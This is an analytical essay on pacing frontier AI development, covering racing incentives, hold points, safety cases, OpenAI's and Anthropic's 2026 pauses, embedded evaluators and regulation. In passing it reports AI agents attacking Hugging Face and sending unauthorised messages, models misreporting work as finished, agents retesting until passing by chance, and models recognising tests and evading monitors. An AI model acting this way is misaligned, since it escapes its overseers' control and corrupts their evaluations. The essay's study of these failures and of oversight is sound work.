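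President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His first remark is the assumption that makes the racing model most dangerous. If only one side can win and losing is as bad as a disaster, then e is 1, and cutting precautions is worth a great deal of risk. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, which shows how hard the third step would be.

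Other critics suspect Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Il Foglio compares the plan to a familiar way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would favour established companies, which could afford to comply more easily than newcomers.

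In the example of the two companies, an enforceable agreement to test would raise each one's expected earnings from $1 billion to $5 billion, so both would want it even if they cared only about money. That Anthropic might profit from a slowdown is therefore weak evidence about whether the danger is real. The worry about newcomers is more serious, because an agreement between today's leaders could protect them from competition as well as from accidents. That is a good reason not to let the leaders write the rules, but the race is still just as dangerous.

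### What rewards a careful developer

Competition doesn't always push companies towards carelessness, because customers dislike faults they can see. When users complained about the flattery in a GPT-4o update, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Suppose customers trusted tested models enough that the company releasing first took only $6.5 billion of the $10 billion, instead of $8 billion. Skipping the test would then bring in an extra $1.5 billion in sales but cost $2 billion in accidents, so the company would test. But customers can reward only what they notice, and many of the users who tried the flattering version before the complaints had preferred it.

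Liability can make skipping tests more expensive. In the example, an accident costs the two companies a total of $40 billion, but the one responsible bears only half. If a court made it pay the whole amount, an untested model would cost its maker $4 billion on average, more than the $3 billion it gains by being first. Both companies would then test without any agreement.

This is a good argument for strict liability, but a company can't pay more than it is worth, and no court could remedy an irreversible catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care but doesn't think liability is enough.

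A careful leader may also change what its rivals do, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Altman promised within a day of the essay to match Anthropic's evaluators, which looks like an example of the same effect.

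But letting evaluators in hurts a company much less than falling behind, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long pause. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence when it is in the lead, but that staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race. Amodei himself concedes that a company can still have some influence from second place, which makes staying in front harder to justify.

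### Delays without an agreement

A company under intense pressure has some freedom to slow down or stop on its own, and OpenAI provides the best evidence of this. In 2026 it paused some of its training, held back its largest run and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no binding agreement required it to. Competitors kept working, and OpenAI remained one of the leading developers.

But most of these delays followed incidents, which can give even a company that cares only about itself a reason to delay. Suppose an accident elsewhere convinces one of the two companies that an untested model has a 20% chance of causing harm, instead of 10%. Its own expected loss doubles to $4 billion, which is more than the $3 billion it would gain by skipping the test, so it tests even though it cares no more about other people than before. OpenAI's pauses in July and August are therefore consistent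 with either responsibility or self-interest after a serious scare. Its conduct before the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of its motives, because it carried on even though some staff had seen the agents' unauthorised messages by late May.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model reached the public. But the company was still dealing with the consequences of the summer's failures, and nobody knows whether it would have done the same after an uneventful year. If developers slow down only after a scare, small steps depend on a scare that someone notices in time and everyone survives.

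Anthropic's later delay is a better test. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no safety or security incident had triggered the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

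A six-week delay is long for one company to accept, but short compared with the time developers have needed to understand their failures. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the frontier advances by about 1.6 points in six weeks, less than the average gain made by a record-breaking model. If a developer is three months ahead and its rivals don't slow down, two six-week delays use up its whole lead. It could delay one or two models without falling behind, but working in small, tested steps means waiting after every step.

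Competition may explain much of the difference between the wait Anthropic has adopted and the longer one its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants required by law. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Some of the gap may have practical causes, since a company can adopt a short wait immediately and lengthen it later. But a wait four to six times as long is roughly what one would expect a company to favour if its competitors had to wait too.

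## What would a small, tested step in building a frontier model consist of?

Waiting between models is useful only if developers spend the time learning something that applies to the next one. Even a developer with no rivals would have to decide how far to go before stopping to test. Taking smaller steps slows development and doesn't always reduce the danger.

### When smaller steps help

In a made-up example, a developer wants to raise a model's capability by 4 units, and a step of size s has a 0.02 × s² chance of causing an irreversible failure. A single step of 4 has a 32% chance of failure. Four steps of 1 have a 2% chance each, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

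Risk could grow with the square of the step size because a larger step makes it more likely both that an earlier safety lesson stops applying and that people can't recover from the resulting failure. Suppose these chances are 0.2 × s and 0.1 × s for a step of size s. The risk of both happening is then 0.02 × s². Halving the step size makes each step a quarter as risky, and the same total progress takes twice as many steps, so the total risk roughly halves.

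If the risk is 0.08 × s, one step of 4 still has a 32% chance of disaster, but four steps of 1 have about 28%. The total is lower than the sum of the four 8% chances only because an irreversible disaster can't happen twice. Risk might follow this formula if every increase in capability brought its own dangers, however carefully the developer approached it.

The danger may also come from crossing a single threshold that earlier tests can't reveal. One of the steps has to cross it, so if crossing it has a 32% chance of causing disaster, dividing the path into smaller steps doesn't reduce that chance. Gillen's AI system, which discovers unintended goals when it first reflects on its own behaviour, is close to an example of this.

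| Steps | Risk grows with the square of the step | Risk grows in proportion to the step | Hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Two of 2 | 15% | 29% | 32% |
| Four of 1 | 8% | 28% | 32% |
| Eight of 0.5 | 4% | 28% | 32% |

Nobody knows which column describes AI best, and the answer may differ from one fault to another. And small steps help only if the developer understands and fixes the faults it finds along the way.

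Steps can also be too small, because testing is itself dangerous. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Suppose every test adds a 0.5% chance of irreversible failure to the risk in the table's squared case. The total risk is then 9.6% with four steps, 7.7% with eight, and 9.5% with sixteen. A developer that made its tests safer could take smaller steps.

### One step, in order

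A careful developer would do roughly the following:

1. choose a unit in which to measure the step;
2. fix how large the step may be;
3. write down how the new model should behave, with a range for each test;
4. run a smaller version;
5. compare its behaviour with the predictions;
6. investigate the surprises, including the pleasant ones;
7. decide whether to go on, using a rule written before the results came in;
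8. keep the ability to go back.

Throughout, it would limit what the model can reach and watch what it does, so that a wrong prediction doesn't turn into a disaster.

The size of a step is hard to measure in a single unit. Computing power is convenient because a developer knows before training starts how much it plans to use, but GPT-5 scored more than 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index while probably using less computing power. Measured capability is closer to what matters, although staff learn it only by training and testing the model. A step can also be measured by autonomy, which is how long a model works before a person checks it, or by access, which is what it can read, change or spend. A company that moves an unchanged model from an isolated test to work on the company's own code greatly increases the model's access without any further training. It therefore makes sense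 to set several limits and end the step when the model reaches any one of them.

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity as part of a shared unit for the industry. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

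A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, its uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity is useful because staff can measure it repeatedly on the same text as a model trains. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Missing those gains is a serious weakness, because training models to reason at length produced the largest recorded steps, o1-mini and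 o1. A developer that limited only perplexity might not have noticed that it was taking those steps.

### An imagined training run

Suppose a company used 100 units of computing power for its current model's RL and wants to use 400 for the next. It decides to end the step at 400 units, or earlier if the model gains 3 points on a capability index. During training, the new model will have only the access that the old one had.

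Staff first use the new method to train two small versions of the model, with about 6 and 25 units of computing power. One test gives each version a task that it could finish sooner by exceeding its instructions. The smaller version does so in 8% of trials and the larger in 6%, so the rate fell by a quarter as computing power quadrupled. If the trend continues, a version trained with 100 units should do it in 4.5% of trials. At that rate, the result of a 1,000-trial test would usually fall between 3.2% and 5.8%, and staff write down that range. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, as the reactor operator's first two readings showed, so staff should test a few more sizes if they can.

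They also predict that the model will report unfinished work as finished in 5% of trials, with a range from 3.6% to 6.4%. The company doesn't release models that do this more than 10% of the time.

The 100-unit version exceeds its instructions in 4.7% of trials, about as predicted, but it misreports its work in 9%, more than predicted. A company that checked only whether the model met the release limit would keep scaling up. Because the staff made a prediction, they can see that something changed between 25 and 100 units, and that the misreporting may get worse by 400.

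They look through the training tasks and find a batch whose automatic grader rewarded any report that sounded complete. They fix the grader, go back to a copy of the model saved before that batch, and resume training. Training the model to pass the failing test might have improved its score without fixing the cause. The repaired version misreports 5.2% of the time, and it does about as well on a second test that the people who made the repair had never seen.

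The full run can now start, with a hold point at 200 units. Staff stop training there, save a copy, and compare the model with a new set of predictions. Under the rule they wrote beforehand, they continue if every result is within its predicted range, return to the last good copy if any result is outside it, and cancel the run if an unexpected result recurs after they thought they had fixed it.

The rule needs to allow for chance results. With 40 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of falling outside its range by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Staff should therefore repeat a surprising test with fresh trials before acting on the result. They also have to decide in advance how many repeats they may run, and keep all the results. Otherwise they could keep testing until the model passed by chance, as some of Claude's agents tried to do.

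A score of zero would be a surprise too. If staff expect a model to exceed its instructions 4% of the time and it never does, it may be better than they hoped, or it may have recognised the test. Even if it didn't recognise the test, its true failure rate may not be zero. A model that fails once in 100 attempts has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so 300 clean trials rule out a 1% failure rate with only 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials. This kind of testing is much better at showing whether a trend has changed than at showing that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

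Going back to the previous model is easy while the only change is a new file of weights, but it gets harder once other work depends on the new model. If the new model has written code for the company or prepared training data for its successor, deleting it doesn't remove its influence. This is a good reason to wait before using a new model in research, as Anthropic now does for 14 days. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back.

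### Fixed intervals of compute

Developers have tried setting the size of a step in advance. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for more efficient methods, so switching to an algorithm that gets the same result from half as many calculations counts as doubling the compute.

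In the draft of its framework that December, OpenAI planned a shorter interval, testing at least once for every twofold rise in compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Before each test, staff would fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks to see the worst it could do, and they would measure it with and without its safeguards. Over a hundredfold rise in compute, OpenAI would have stopped to test six times along the way, and Anthropic three times.

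*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued for OpenAI's interval over Anthropic's. Earlier research had found that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The assessment argued that another change could alter the risks within a threefold increase or less, so Anthropic's interval might be unsafe.

The example doesn't quite support the conclusion, because a change that takes a fivefold rise can't fit between two tests a factor of four apart. A change that takes a threefold rise could fit. If such a change were equally likely to begin at any point between tests on a logarithmic scale, Anthropic would have had about a 21% chance of running no test while it was under way. OpenAI would always have run at least one. But such a test helps only if it measures the right thing and the company's staff recognise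 a small change as the start of a large one.

Both companies later moved away from simple intervals. Anthropic's October 2024 revision called for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed. That could mean either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which staff would judge from tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Version 3.0, which had safety goals and risk reports, followed in February 2026.

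OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

Thresholds are a better guide than compute to what a developer should do about a dangerous ability, but they don't determine how far the developer may train before checking for one. A reactor crew needs both kinds of rule, because it has to know how much fuel to add before the next reading and which reading means it should stop.

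### What OpenAI did from August to November

OpenAI went through much of this procedure in 2026, though a careful planner would have ordered the steps differently. The table separates what the company had publicly settled beforehand from what it decided under pressure.

| Decision | Fixed beforehand | Decided at the time | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow work on Astra, 7 August | The Critical threshold, and the need for safeguards during development | Which work to pause and which safeguards were enough | Astra's test results, from 1 September |
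| Restart the largest RL run, 28 August | No public standard | New safety and security requirements | Test results for Astra, but none for the smaller runs |
| Resume training, 1 October | No public standard | How long to wait and what to fix first | An account of attacks on its own defences, 23 October |
| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | No public limit on how much worse a model could get | That two regressions were too serious | The nature of the regressions |
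| Review models between stages, described 18 November | That a review takes place | Whether the protections are sufficient | A description of the process |

OpenAI came closest to a true hold point with Astra. It had published the first version of its framework in 2023, long before any of its models approached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule this out for Astra. The next day, the company paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*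 (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown.

The company acted without waiting for proof, because it could not rule out the danger. This is the opposite of the burden of proof that Miles Brundage had feared. The framework still left much open. For example, OpenAI judged for itself which safeguards would be sufficient.

OpenAI's decision about the largest RL run looks more like the fourth and fifth items of the procedure, because it held that run back while it studied smaller ones. In its September account of the restart, OpenAI wrote mostly about the safety and security of the training environment, and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

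That account also gave impressive results for Astra. In one test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action by the model, and Astra never tried to get around the block. It also refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in cybersecurity misuse tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the large run was for future versions of Astra. The tests showed that its starting point was fairly good, but not how much further training would change it. To judge that, outsiders would have needed the results of the smaller runs and a prediction for the large one, and OpenAI gave neither in the September account. GPT-6.1 Astra soon provided evidence that a good starting point is not enough.

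On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The requirements it had introduced in August had left a gap, though OpenAI recognised this failure much sooner than it had the agents' messages in May.

OpenAI had better evidence about security for the second restart. Before training resumed on 1 October, it set teams of AI agents to attack its strengthened research systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard. OpenAI repaired the flaws and decided to train without internet access for now. It concluded only that it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes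 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Attacking a repair is a much better test than installing it. But the public learned about these attacks three weeks after training had resumed, and mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in the company's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they said in October they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. The attacks also tested whether a model could get out, not whether the next model would be less inclined to try.

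When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it could still go back to the base model. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI hoped to use that model for further RL, so it would not have to repeat the pretraining. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

OpenAI's standard is less clear. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception, but later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors.

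The regression in GPT-6.2 may well have been milder. But without a published limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether it held both models to the same standard or accepted a regression in the second that it had rejected in the first. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. If he's right, a rule that each model must do as well as the last is too weak.

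By November OpenAI had made its procedure more regular. It reviews a model's safety between research and internal use, and again between internal and external use. These reviews are hold points at which the next step is wider access to the model. A committee called the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. Requiring a review is better than deciding from scratch after each incident, but developers also need to know what result would make a model fail the review.

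OpenAI's later proposals show what a more complete rule might look like. Pachocki wants developers to commit to capability limits that they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring. OpenAI's essay of 30 November adds that the first limit should depend on how well people can monitor a model. This is a good design for a hold point, but the essay doesn't put a number on the limit or on the monitoring, and nobody has yet set where the hold point would be.

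### Putting the evidence together

A developer that has collected all these results still has to explain why they justify the next step, and a safety case is meant to provide that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release, and it counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers in *Safety Cases*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute.

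A safety case starts with a claim, such as "using 400 units of computing power for this RL run will not lead to severe harm". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that it might use:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one;
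- the model can be trusted not to cause one, although it could;
- credible AI advisers judge that it is safe, which may matter once AI systems are much more powerful than people.

The first kind is the easiest to test, but developers lose it as their models improve. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack, because it has rated the model Critical. OpenAI has to rely instead on controls and on the model's good behaviour, for which the evidence is weaker.

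Writing the argument out shows how many claims it depends on. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure of the conclusion. The developer can be more confident if it has several safeguards, each sufficient on its own, but only if the same fault is unlikely to defeat them all.

On 29 September, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases, which cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend checking training tasks both with AI agents and by hand, so that models don't learn to cheat, and keeping records that nobody can alter. The automatic graders should not see a model's chain of thought, since a model that learned which thoughts scored well might stop writing down the others.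 Developers should also measure how often a model recognises tests, and set a level at which they will stop.

That last recommendation is the most useful, because it means setting a number in advance. Such a limit would have to be applied to models like GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to turn the guidelines into established practice.

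People who work on safety in older industries have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. The three are at the University of York, which has long researched safety cases for industries such as aviation. They define a safety case as covering deployment "in a given context", but a frontier model rarely has just one. The same model may write a schoolchild's essay and run a company's servers, and evidence that it is safe for writing essays is of little use in judging whether it is safe for running servers.

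Even a safety case for a machine with a single purpose can be done badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. An AI company could make the same mistake if it decided to train a model first and then asked its staff to write down why that was safe.

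The Nimrod's engineers could have inspected the aircraft, but a developer has to argue for the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet, using smaller models and its own predictions about the next one. That makes a safety case for a whole training run very hard to write. A case for the next 100 units of computing power is more manageable, because the developer can base it on a model that staff have just tested and specify which results at the next hold point would prove it wrong.

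## Who could make the steps binding, and what would it cost?

A developer that sets its own hold point can also waive it. OpenAI's review committees, for example, are part of the organisation that wants the training run to finish. The regulator at Flamanville could see the test results, could refuse permission, and didn't answer to EDF. No outside body meets all three conditions for an AI company today. Evaluators are starting to see a good deal but can't stop anything. Governments could give themselves the power to stop a training run, but they see little of what happens in one.

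### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
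| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will get relevant code and data, records of RL runs that include the model's reasoning and its rewards, and intermediate versions of models to question, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is far more access than outside testers had in 2025, when some had days with an unfinished version of o3. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the material looks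 bad.

The limits on talking to people are harder to defend. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

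Suppose five of the 100 people who work on a training run know about a problem. Evaluators who talk to ten of the 100, picked at random, have a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If they talk to 50, the chance is 97%. But if the company picks the ten, the chance could be zero even when nobody means to hide anything, because managers may not know who has seen what. Evaluators who could examine only an agreed model over an agreed period, and talk only to approved staff, might easily have missed the agents' unauthorised messages, which only one team at OpenAI noticed in May.

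OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This didn't persuade three safety researchers whom the company had recently fired. They had worked closely on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over how they shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's promise.

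Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the criticism. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which matters more for hold points. Transluce's second visit, planned for early 2027, comes closest, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

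The agreements do give assessors a right they used to lack. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model in 2025, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to the company for approval (METR, 2025). Apollo can now say publicly what it wasn't allowed to see and how that weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the deal. Researchers at Nightingale think the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, Apollo can say so but can't stop OpenAI from continuing to train.

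### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has kept its own promise more fully. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

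Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because outsiders can't otherwise know enough about the risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic calls the parallel imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR is independent and can only publish.

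Another difficulty is that an evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as auditors of company accounts have shown more than once. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm, and will pay it for its work as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

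A separate METR review, begun before the September pledge, shows both the value and the limits of good access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have learned this without such access. But METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

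Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is fair, and it also supports having at least one evaluator who answers to the public, since a government inspector could read the whole file and act on it without publishing it.

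### Laws that hold developers to their own rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have to publish a safety framework and follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks they find in internal use. They don't have to hire an outside auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little if a company can gain $1 billion by skipping a test.

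New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It creates an oversight office and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois legislators have considered the same questions in SB 315.

The European Union goes further, on paper. Under its AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, finished in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories promise to run quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at "trigger points" they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or access, and to go ahead with development only if they judge the risk acceptable. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, though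 Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model taken off the European market.

The code is the only one of these rules that comes close to governing the size of a step. It applies during training, and its trigger points resemble the intervals that Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves in 2023. But it lets each developer decide how far apart the points are and how much risk is acceptable. The Commission's strongest power is to remove a model from sale, which has no effect on a model that was never going to be sold, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

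California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied before training began. It would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI has since come to support part of this idea. In September 2026 it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. No American state law in force requires such documentation.

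All of these laws are stronger on incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours, and the European code allows between two and fifteen days depending on the harm. But these periods generally start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Most of the delay in the 2026 incidents came before that point, and to shorten it a law would have to set a deadline for developers to read their own records.

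California's definition is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

A state can also sue afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no evaluator has seen, but it comes months after the training run has ended.

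### What the frameworks leave out

SB 53 enforces developers' own promises, so its value depends on what they promise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Reviewers have found that such documents lack detail on the points that matter most for small steps.

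In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would tolerate, named a capability level at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on their plans to control superintelligence and gave none of them higher than a D.

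These scores depend on which criteria the reviewers chose, and a company can behave better than its documents suggest. But an outsider would need the missing items to tell whether a developer had broken its commitments.

Even a written threshold doesn't settle who decides whether a model has crossed it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees about the risk but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

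Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence that it already had. Cotra works at METR but had no part in METR's review and didn't see the redacted material.

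The disagreement may be honest, because rates of progress are hard to measure and the baseline is debatable, but the company's reading remains in effect while the debate continues.

### Promises between companies and governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised better internal controls and independent outside assessment. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI counts its four assessments towards it and Anthropic mentioned it when it gave METR access. The accord doesn't specify how much outside assessors must be allowed to see, so two companies with very different arrangements can both claim to comply.

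Koch (2026), who helps people at AI companies report wrongdoing, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff shows the danger of self-policing. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, self-policing relies heavily on employees willing to tell outsiders about problems, and employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information will be more careful about what they share.

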